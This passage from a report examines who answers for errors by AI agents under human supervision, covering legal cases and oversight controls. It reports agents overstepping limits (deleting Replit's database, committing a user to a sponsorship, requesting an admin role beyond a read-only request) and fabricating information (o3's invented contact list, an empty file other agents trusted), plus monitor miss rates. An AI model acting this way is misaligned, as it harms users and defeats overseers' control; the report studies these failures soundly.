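| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Blame may extend to the manager and the builder | A lack of blame may be acceptable, but someone must be able to explain the error |
| Himmelreich | The manager had control through the decision to use the agents | The manager still had control, but may have an excuse |
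| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | Blame belongs indirectly to those who made the system too risky | The harm is blameless, so there is no gap |
| Königs | Whoever was careless is to blame | There may be a gap, but it matters little |
| Tigard | Existing practices can identify who should answer or take blame | The same practices still apply, so there is no gap |
| Kiener | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to prevent the error must answer, and some may be to blame | They must all still answer |
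| Danaher | The gap is not a welcome one, because nobody faced a tragic choice | The same |

Under most of these positions, someone other than the coordinator could be to blame in the original case. Even Matthias's argument excuses the manager only for the misreading, not for giving one person more work than she could check, which was predictable and under the manager's control. The responsibility gap is therefore a poor defence for an organisation that overloads its supervisors.

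The positions differ more when everyone has taken care. On Königs's view, the company could fix the booking without much concern that nobody was to blame. On Kiener's view, the restaurant's owner could still demand an explanation from the people involved, who would wrong the owner by refusing.

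## Who is liable in law

The restaurant's owner may want money as well as an explanation. A court can order the kitchen company to pay without finding that anyone deserved blame. The owner has to prove different things for different kinds of claim. The coordinator's hurried approval can determine who pays in some claims but is irrelevant to others.

### Broken promises and false statements

The simplest claim is for breach of contract. The owner has to prove that the company agreed to install the oven on 4 March and didn't, and that this caused a loss. In English law and other common-law systems, a company that promises a fixed date is usually liable for missing it even if everyone took care, so it makes no difference whether the coordinator studied the approval prompt for four minutes or two seconds.

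The amount is harder to settle. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits, because it had no reason to expect the mill to stand idle in the meantime. A company that fits restaurant kitchens can much more easily foresee that a restaurant without an oven will lose income, especially if the company knows the reopening date.

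The owner could also sue over the apology email's false statement that the oven would be late. The best-known ruling on a false statement by a company's AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused the refund.

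The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them. The tribunal ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

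The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* does not bind other courts. In a message to fellow academics, the law scholar Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave no evidence of how it had tested the chatbot. A company that could prove careful testing might defeat a similar claim, because the customer must show negligence as well as a false statement.

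No employee had approved the chatbot's answer. If one had, Air Canada could have offered the approval as evidence of reasonable care. The strength of that evidence would depend on whether the employee could have spotted the mistake. The kitchen company's approval log would be poor evidence, because the coordinator could not have spotted the misread date from her prompt. The restaurant relied on the apology when it cancelled its staff's shifts, and it had little reason to question a message from its own contractor.

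### Agents, employees and software

A company can also be liable for what others do on its behalf. Under the law of agency, a contract made by a human agent binds the company if the agent had actual authority to make it, or if the company gave the other side reasonable grounds to believe the agent did, which lawyers call apparent authority. The party trying to enforce the contract has to prove one or the other.

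Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent agreed to a Davos sponsorship while he slept. He had never authorised it, so to hold him to the deal, the organisers would have needed to show that he had made it reasonable to believe the agent could commit him to a large payment. The dispute ended without a ruling on that question. Yao reports that the organisers threatened to bar Heyneman from the event after he said he could not pay, and that he eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend.

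Agency law fits software awkwardly because an AI agent, unlike a human one, cannot agree to act for someone, owe that person duties, or be made to pay for exceeding its authority. Electronic-commerce law often avoids the problem by treating software as a means of making contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms, so a business cannot escape a contract merely because no human looked at it. If Heyneman had clicked "approve" on the sponsorship terms, even without reading them, he would have found it much harder to deny authority, because courts generally hold people to terms they have accepted.

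An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The claimant has to prove that an employee committed a wrong, such as negligence, and that it was sufficiently connected with the job. An AI agent is not an employee and cannot be negligent in law, so the employer is not liable under this rule for what the agent itself does.

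Yao proposes borrowing some of the doctrine anyway. Employers are usually not liable when an employee abandons the job for a "frolic" of their own. By analogy, if an AI agent drifts away from the task its user authorised, a court could hold the company that built it liable. The agent's trace would help show where it departed from the task. The analogy is little help to the kitchen company, because the scheduling agent was still doing its assigned job when it misread the date, and employers are ordinarily liable for mistakes of that kind.

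Because the coordinator is an employee, the company is liable if she was negligent in approving the change, even without proof that the company itself was at fault. If she did everything a reasonable person could have done in the circumstances, the owner has to show that the company itself was careless, for example in how it organised her work. A company that tells a customer "our employee should have checked" may therefore be helping to prove the customer's case.

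### Whether to judge the review or the conditions for it

To win a negligence case, a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard of care, and caused a loss the law recognises. English and American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, although someone who lost money by relying on a careless statement may be able to recover it. The standard of care therefore matters most when an agent's mistake injures someone or damages property, but it would also affect a claim over the apology email.

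Lawyers disagree about what reasonable care requires when a person supervises AI. A court could ask whether the reviewer checked the output. This test has practical advantages, since the reviewer was often the last person able to stop the mistake, and professionals could not excuse themselves by blaming the software. But it can also protect a company that gives its reviewers an impossible job, as long as the company can identify someone who clicked "approve".

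In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that courts should ask whether the deployer made effective review possible. If the law expects people to do what they cannot do reliably, Htin writes, it makes them a "liability sponge" for the system's defects. Under Htin's proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it put someone in charge of an AI system without designing the work around human abilities, especially in high-risk uses. Reasonable care would include training people to understand how the system works and recognise how it fails.

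Htin builds on a formula associated with the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which:

B < P × L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Few precautions prevent every accident, so P × L should include only the harm that the precaution would have prevented.

Suppose the scheduling agent handles 5,200 dates a year and misreads one in a thousand, and each misreading costs a customer £2,000. The expected loss is £10,400 a year. Reviewing every date for four minutes, at £20 an hour, would cost about £6,900. If reviewers caught every error, the company would be negligent not to pay for the reviews. If they caught only 40%, the reviews would prevent £4,160 of loss and would not be worth their cost. But suppose the agent builder could spend £1,000 on a prompt that showed both dates and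 the supplier's email, and this halved the errors. The prompt would prevent £5,200 of loss in the first year. On these invented figures, failing to improve the prompt looks more negligent than failing to review every change.

Htin makes a similar argument about builders, drawing on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. A builder can improve a prompt once, whereas each of its customers would have to keep checking for the same error. Htin would presume a builder negligent when its system causes unexplained harm, unless the builder can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing AI risk. Texas already gives some protection from liability to developers that comply with such standards.

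Under this approach, a company can complete the paperwork without changing how people work. One framework Htin recommends has 36 questions about how people and an AI system will collaborate. The kitchen company could answer them all and still leave one coordinator to handle six agents and a telephone. Htin also writes that the breach would be "mathematically evident" if a deployer skipped these steps to save money, but P and L are usually estimates that the two sides will dispute. A better test would be whether reviewers had enough time and information in practice. The company could support its case with records of how long reviews took and how many planted errors reviewers found.

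The two standards are compatible. A reviewer with plenty of time can be careless, and a company can carelessly overload a diligent reviewer. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs such as negligence, can deal with most of these problems if legislators and judges make targeted changes. For instance, courts already face uncertain causes in medical negligence cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. Yao accepts that a company can foresee errors in general even if it cannot predict a particular one, but finds that dividing fault among several parties remains a harder problem.

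California's *AB 316*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or claim that someone else was partly at fault. Under this law, the kitchen company could not defend itself by arguing that the scheduling agent acted on its own, but it could claim that the agent's builder was partly at fault.

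### A jury divides the fault

The clearest example of divided fault is a car crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla over the system's design and warnings.

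Because McGee had admitted that it was his job to watch the road, Tesla asked the court to decide the case in its favour before trial. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida allowed the design and warning claims to go to a jury in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Under Florida law, an accident can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially, so McGee's fault did not rule out Tesla's.

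The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use Autopilot on a rural road with junctions. In three months, the system had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often parked briefly after a strikeout and then switched Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

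McGee also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom reasoned that a driver can know he is responsible for a car without understanding what the car will fail to do. The coordinator, too, could know she was responsible for her schedule without understanding what the AI agent would fail to do.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that it put the other 67% on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla had to pay $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation. The jury had valued the parents' suffering at $59 million, and the estate's award was about a third of that, so McGee's share of the fault greatly reduced the compensation Tesla had to pay. But the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the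 total to about $243 million.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, business and insurance groups supported the appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argued that a manufacturer should not pay for the obvious recklessness of a driver who was overriding the system with the accelerator. The plaintiffs had faulted Tesla for omitting limits on where Autopilot worked, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The groups replied that these features were not standard in 2019 and that more automatic braking could cause accidents.

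The point about braking is reasonable, since a car that stops for an imaginary hazard may be hit from behind. The point about industry practice is less persuasive for the driver-facing camera and the limits on where the system works, because General Motors had been selling a system with both since 2017. However, the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have looked for his phone even without Autopilot.

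The victims' side told the appeal court in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The verdict therefore stands for now, but an appeal court could still reject its reasoning.

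Few juries have considered the question because Tesla has settled many similar cases. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a confidential settlement in September 2026 over a fatal crash into a parked fire engine. The judge in that case had earlier found the name "Autopilot" misleading.

The same reasoning could apply to the builder of an AI agent. If the builder's records show that people approve almost every prompt without reading it, the builder can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen their inattention. But a missed appointment or a duplicate payment usually causes only financial loss, which American product liability law generally does not cover. The jury based its 33% figure on the evidence in one accident, so the figure is not a formula for dividing fault in others.

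### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will give people a clearer way to claim compensation from the makers of defective software. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. According to the Council of the EU's text, software counts as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They must prove that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, which makes it defective, and that the defect caused their damage.

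AI can make a defect hard to prove. The directive therefore lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and requires them to presume a defect if it refuses. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove the defect or link. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

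A hurried approval would give the manufacturer only a weak defence. Under the Council of the EU's text, reasonably foreseeable misuse includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also bars manufacturers from paying a victim less because a third party contributed to the damage. If an agent's defect injured a customer after the coordinator approved its action, the builder would have to compensate the customer in full, though it might then recover part of the money from the coordinator's employer under national law. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award.

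The restaurant could not use these rules, because they compensate individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. They also exclude property used only for work and data used for work. A person could claim the cost of recovering family photographs that a defective agent destroyed, but a business could not claim for a deleted customer database like the one in the Replit incident.

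The model builder may be liable as well as the agent builder, because the directive covers manufacturers of defective components. The model builder can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the design of the agent product or in the agent builder's instructions. This defence could matter for the misread date, because the model chose the wrong order but the prompt that hid the date was part of the agent builder's product.

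The directive's effect will be uneven at first. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer update from the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, while twelve other countries had draft legislation. If a country misses the deadline, an individual there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, because directives bind governments. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Products already on the market stay under the older rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

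The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring negligence claims. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. Negligence claims, including any claim that a deployer overloaded its supervisors, therefore still depend on national law.

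### Duties to make oversight work

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act come closer to Htin's standard, because they concern the conditions for overseeing high-risk systems, such as the overseer's training and authority. But neither article applies yet, since an amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates that regulation to July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery.

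Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

The scheduling agent would probably stay outside these rules even after 2027. The National Law Review lists employment among the areas that can make a stand-alone system high-risk, but the Act's category covers systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics. An agent that moves a technician because a date has changed does not do that. If it began to assign the best jobs to technicians it rated as fast workers, it would be much more likely to count as high-risk.

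A breach of the Act does not by itself entitle a victim to compensation, but it can help their claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A court deciding a negligence claim might also treat Article 26 as evidence of what a reasonable deployer does.

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not an offence. It advises organisations to limit what agents can do, decide which actions need human approval, and check that approvals remain effective as people become used to trusting the agent. According to a Mondaq article, it also calls for automated monitors where agents have real autonomy. In a negligence case, a claimant could cite the framework to show that the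 company had been warned that people might approve actions out of habit.

### Taking liability away from the driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns some liability in advance. Once the relevant provisions are in force, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving vehicle will be a "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, they will be immune from offences arising from the way the vehicle drives, such as running a red light. The company that obtained the authorisation will be responsible for how the vehicle drives and may face fines or lose the authorisation. The government has been aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

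The person keeps some duties, such as making sure the vehicle is insured. They must also take over if the vehicle signals them to, but it has to give them enough time, and their immunity ends once that time has passed. An Act of 2018 allows the victim to claim compensation from the vehicle's insurer, which can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. This means an injured pedestrian does not have to work out whether the software or the driver made the mistake.

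In the Autopilot case, by contrast, McGee was expected to supervise throughout, and the jury divided the fault years later. The British immunity would not have protected him, because it applies only to vehicles that can drive themselves safely without a person monitoring them, and Autopilot required constant attention. No comparable authorisation exists for office agents, so the coordinator cannot point to an official decision that she was entitled to look away.

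### What professionals promise when they sign

Some people accept a personal duty to check the work they approve. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Yao notes that the court criticised the lawyers for abandoning their role as gatekeepers by submitting the cases and standing by them after others questioned whether they existed. The court fined them and their firm $5,000. Haste would have been a poor excuse, since they could have looked up the cases before filing.

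Under the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics guidance, how closely a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. A list of ideas for a meeting may need little checking, while a citation in a court document needs a great deal. A lawyer's signature matters because the court and the client rely on the lawyer's judgement as well as the text.

Professional rules can also apply to the people who organise the work. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), after lawyers had again cited invented cases, the High Court in London called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical and effective measures. International auditing standards go further on resources. They require the partner in charge of an audit to determine whether the team has enough people, technology and time, and to act if it does not, for example by asking for more. The partner remains responsible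 for the audit's quality even if they sign despite a shortage.

The Mondaq article warns that a professional who always defers to an agent may eventually abdicate their role. If the agent then causes harm, investigators will ask whether the professional exercised independent judgement. The coordinator has no professional licence to lose, and a company cannot give her an auditor's duties by putting her name in a log. But she also lacks an auditor's formal grounds for demanding more time.

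### Who pays in the end

The company that compensates the customer may recover some of the cost from its software supplier. Suppose the restaurant wins £9,000 from the kitchen company, and everyone agrees that the agent builder's prompt caused the mistake. Software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over a fixed period. If the kitchen company pays the builder £200 a month and the limit is one year's fees, it can recover only £2,400. It must bear the other £6,600 itself, although the builder could have prevented the loss.

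The contract may also make the customer responsible for checking the agent's output. The builder would then cite the coordinator's approval, no matter how little the prompt showed her. Two businesses can thus agree to the standard based only on whether someone reviewed the work, even if a court would otherwise have considered whether review was feasible. English courts can refuse to enforce unreasonable limits in a supplier's standard terms, but a small company may not want to pay for a lawsuit to challenge them.

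An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. AI suppliers commonly offer one for copyright claims over their models' output, but that would not help a company facing a claim over a missed appointment. An indemnity can also require the customer to protect the supplier from claims over the customer's use of the agent. Under the new EU directive, manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person, but they can still negotiate who bears the cost between themselves. For example, the Council of the EU's text allows a manufacturer to give up its right to recover money from a small company that supplied defective software.

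Insurance may cover what the kitchen company cannot recover. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the company would probably need professional indemnity cover for a customer's lost income. If its policy covered the mistake and left it to pay the first £2,500, the insurer would pay the remaining £6,500 and could pursue the builder up to the contract's limit. But some insurers now exclude AI. Since January 2026, standard American policy wording has included optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover, and insurers can add similar ones to other policies. If the kitchen company's policy had such an exclusion, the company would bear the cost itself.

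Htin expects insurers to improve safety by charging less to companies that take precautions. This could work if an insurer asked how many agents each person supervised and how long reviews took. If it asked only whether a human approved every action, it would give companies a reason to add more approval prompts.

The coordinator is unlikely to pay any of the £9,000, though the law does not entirely rule it out. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer's insurer to recover from a lorry driver the compensation it had paid to a colleague he had negligently injured. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

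## Arrangements that match responsibility to control

Liability law settles who pays after a mistake, but an organisation can bring responsibility and control closer together before one happens. It can give the supervisor a real chance to catch errors, or hold accountable the people who already have that chance. A remedy that does neither may prevent some errors, but the supervisor will still take the blame for the rest.

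### Which controls reach the errors

For each of its 95 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recorded which kinds of control could have both detected the error and reached it. Several controls could qualify for the same run, and the study also identified the most direct one.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
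| A task contract that fixes the goal, limits and permissions at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| A rule for stopping an agent that is stuck | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded sources for stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Rules that software enforces during the run | 30 (32%) | 3 |

At the kitchen company, an independent judge could have compared the new calendar entry with the supplier's email. A task contract could have barred the scheduling agent from moving a confirmed installation by more than a few days without asking. The agent could have rechecked the date by asking the supplier to write the month in words. Each of these was more likely to catch the misread date than a prompt that hid it.

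The judge's 74% is probably too high, because a second model may make the same mistake as the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A judge that also reads "04/03" as 3 April would approve the change. The company could reduce this risk by using a different model as the judge, or by giving the judge information the scheduling agent lacked, such as the original order.

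Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error. Someone also has to notice the error before restoring anything.

These figures are Claude's judgements, based on the traces, of what might have worked. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The runs included no human supervisors, so the 33% for human review estimates what a reviewer could have caught, and real reviewers may catch much less. Hardly any of the runs touched outside systems, so we can also learn little from the study about controls that protect bank accounts or live databases.

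### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission prompts, so one remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people to approve plans rather than each small step. The gap may reflect what plans contain as well as how carefully people read them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to plant the same error in a plan and in a prompt and compare how often people caught it.

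*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that asks the user to approve fewer actions. Its agents can read logs and documentation freely and, by default, can change files within the user's project. They must always ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The user therefore still decides whether to commit the project to a large piece of work.

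Approving a plan would not have caught the misread date, because the plan was sound. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They suggest batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents a similar design for an approval screen that links a proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence.

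With batch review, the coordinator would have seen the new April dates for the technician, the van and the customer's email together. She might have wondered why an installation was slipping by a month, or she might have been reassured because all the dates agreed. So the screen would also need to show the supplier's email.

A supervisor who approves a plan can fairly be held accountable for its goal and limits, but not for details the plan left out, such as a date. If a company adopts plan-level review, it has to make someone else accountable for the steps in between. Otherwise, it reduces the supervisor's control without reducing her responsibility.

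### Rules set in advance

People could also decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved each action, and a second relied on an automated reviewer. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

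Standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, about 20 percentage points less than individual approval and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent setting them.

The main reason is that people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 and rules allowed only 15. Their reluctance to commit doesn't explain why people who had set rules approved more than people who faced every action individually. Perhaps they assumed the rules were already protecting them. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't establish the reason.

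The result should make employers wary of having supervisors write their own rules. Choosing "ask" leaves the decision to a busy person later, even though it feels cautious. If a company knows its agents should never move a confirmed installation on their own, it can make that a firm rule for everyone, and whoever wrote the rule should then answer for it.

### Automated reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. A separate classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval.

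In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch. A hurried person might have missed it because the request for access looked familiar.

In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did, and people caught only six of the 116 it missed. Having a person check everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6% and brought back all the prompts.

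Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

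Automated review may have less of an advantage when an action is merely unwanted. In Yan's experiment, individual human approval blocked slightly more of the unwanted actions than the automated reviewer did, although the difference could easily be due to chance. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database without knowing much about the user, but it can't tell that a purchase goes beyond a request without understanding what the user wanted. A check like Anthropic's would probably not have caught the misread date, because moving an appointment destroys nothing.

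An automated reviewer also works better if it can block an action than if it can only warn about it. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers whose coding agents inserted malicious code. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the code. Some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

The safety gain from automated review depends on how much more work the agents do as a result. In the experiment, people let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so a company that ran eight times as many commands because nobody had to approve them would let through about as many dangerous ones as before. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automated review submit about 25% more code changes.

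### Who answers for an automated approval

When software approves an action, the company's records may show an approval that no person gave. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared product documentation with terms of service, using 121 archived items covering four coding agents and seven providers. The clearest conflict involved the coding tool Cursor. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion before using it, but its documentation describes a feature that evaluates changes itself and approves those below a risk threshold a person set in advance.

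Farrag and Saber found no documented feature that records whether the user carried out the check the terms require. The other tools handled merging new code differently. One barred the agent from merging its own work, another required a person to step in, and the last only advised review. The researchers withdrew or corrected several of their claims about missing features after other readers checked them, and the documents don't show how people use the tools or how a court would treat the terms. But there is a clear conflict in Cursor's case, because the user has to answer for a judgement that the product was designed to make for them.

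A fairer division of responsibility would follow the decisions each person made. Suppose an automated reviewer approves a £4,000 payment to the wrong supplier. If the manager had set it to approve anything under £5,000, the manager should explain that limit. If the builder had advertised that the reviewer compares every payment with the invoice, and it didn't, the builder should explain the failure. The employee who started the agent should answer for her instructions, but for the approval only if someone had asked her to check it and shown her the invoice.

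Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible, since the classifier misses some dangerous actions, but it leaves users to judge which changes are high-stakes. Someone who accepts the default and never reads the advice could later be accused of ignoring it. An employer can prevent this by listing the actions a person must review and making the software stop before taking them.

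### Limits that other systems enforce

Summer Yue's email agent stopped following her instruction when the instruction dropped out of its memory, but a limit built into the email system would still have applied. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a website built on this principle, where the agent can propose changes but cannot write to the live database or publish a page.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting such limits according to risk. An agent can read low-risk information with a narrow, logged permission. For medium-risk operations, the server that holds the data or runs the service must check the request. Payments, deletions, external messages, software releases and changes to permissions require fresh approval from the resource's owner. Under this scheme, the apology to the restaurant would have needed separate approval because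 it was an external message. That would have given the coordinator a second chance to notice the date, although she might have approved the email as quickly as she approved the calendar.

Some checks can use information from outside the agent's work. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* gives the example of an agent that handles invoices. It might settle small discrepancies alone, but a change to a supplier's bank details would go through a separate verification process that the agent doesn't control. The kitchen company's calendar could similarly be set to keep the date of a confirmed installation until the customer accepted a new one. The restaurant's owner was expecting the oven in March and would probably have questioned the change to April.

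These limits help most against actions that an agent should never take alone. They would have protected the database that Replit's agent deleted. They help less when the agent makes a wrong choice within its permissions, which helps explain why rules enforced during the run were the most direct control in only three of the 95 runs.

Firm limits also slow the work down, and people tend to loosen them. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. The broadest rules no longer apply under automated review, and Anthropic has added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that its classifier is designed never to approve. If an administrator controls the limits, the settings show that the administrator, not the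 coordinator, could have prevented a forbidden action.

### Time to reverse a decision

Companies can also let an agent act but delay when its action becomes final. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests this for medium-risk actions. The user gets a notification that doesn't interrupt her work, and she has a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. Low-risk actions go ahead with only a log entry, and high-risk ones wait for approval.

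Thirty seconds is enough time to spot a typing mistake in an email just sent, but it would not have helped the coordinator, who was on the phone. If the company had held all customer messages about changed dates until five o'clock, she could have reviewed them together in a quieter hour. The technician's release could have waited until then too. The delay would have done little harm for an installation several weeks away, but it would be unacceptable for a customer waiting outside a locked building.

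A cancellation window can make a supervisor responsible for actions she never noticed, because her silence counts as consent. The log may later show that she had a chance to stop an action and didn't take it. The company should hold her responsible for not stopping it only if she was on duty, had seen the notification and had the information to judge the action.

A delay leaves more time for another control to catch an error, such as a judge that reads the emails or a customer who replies that the date is wrong. It doesn't make the error easier to recognise, so companies should reserve long delays for actions they can't reverse and use the waiting time for a check.

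### Recorded sources for stored facts

An agent that stores a fact can also record its source. Recording sources would have been the most direct control in more of the 95 failed runs than any other measure, mainly because so many agents had made things up. A rule against storing claims without a source would have blocked those claims at once.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the contents, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A label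 showing who had created the file, and from what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real contact list.

Recorded sources would have helped less with the misread date. The supplier's email was real, so a note reading "source: supplier's email" would have made the wrong date look more reliable. The calendar would have needed to show the original text, "04/03", beside the agent's interpretation, "3 April". The staffing agent or the coordinator could then have seen that the date was ambiguous.

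Keeping the source text and showing it to the supervisor takes some storage and crowds the screen, and someone still has to read it. It also makes blame fairer after a failure. The builder has to answer for a fact that the record shows the agent invented, while a supervisor who had the original text in front of her is more responsible for her approval than if the prompt had hidden it.

### Workload and protected time

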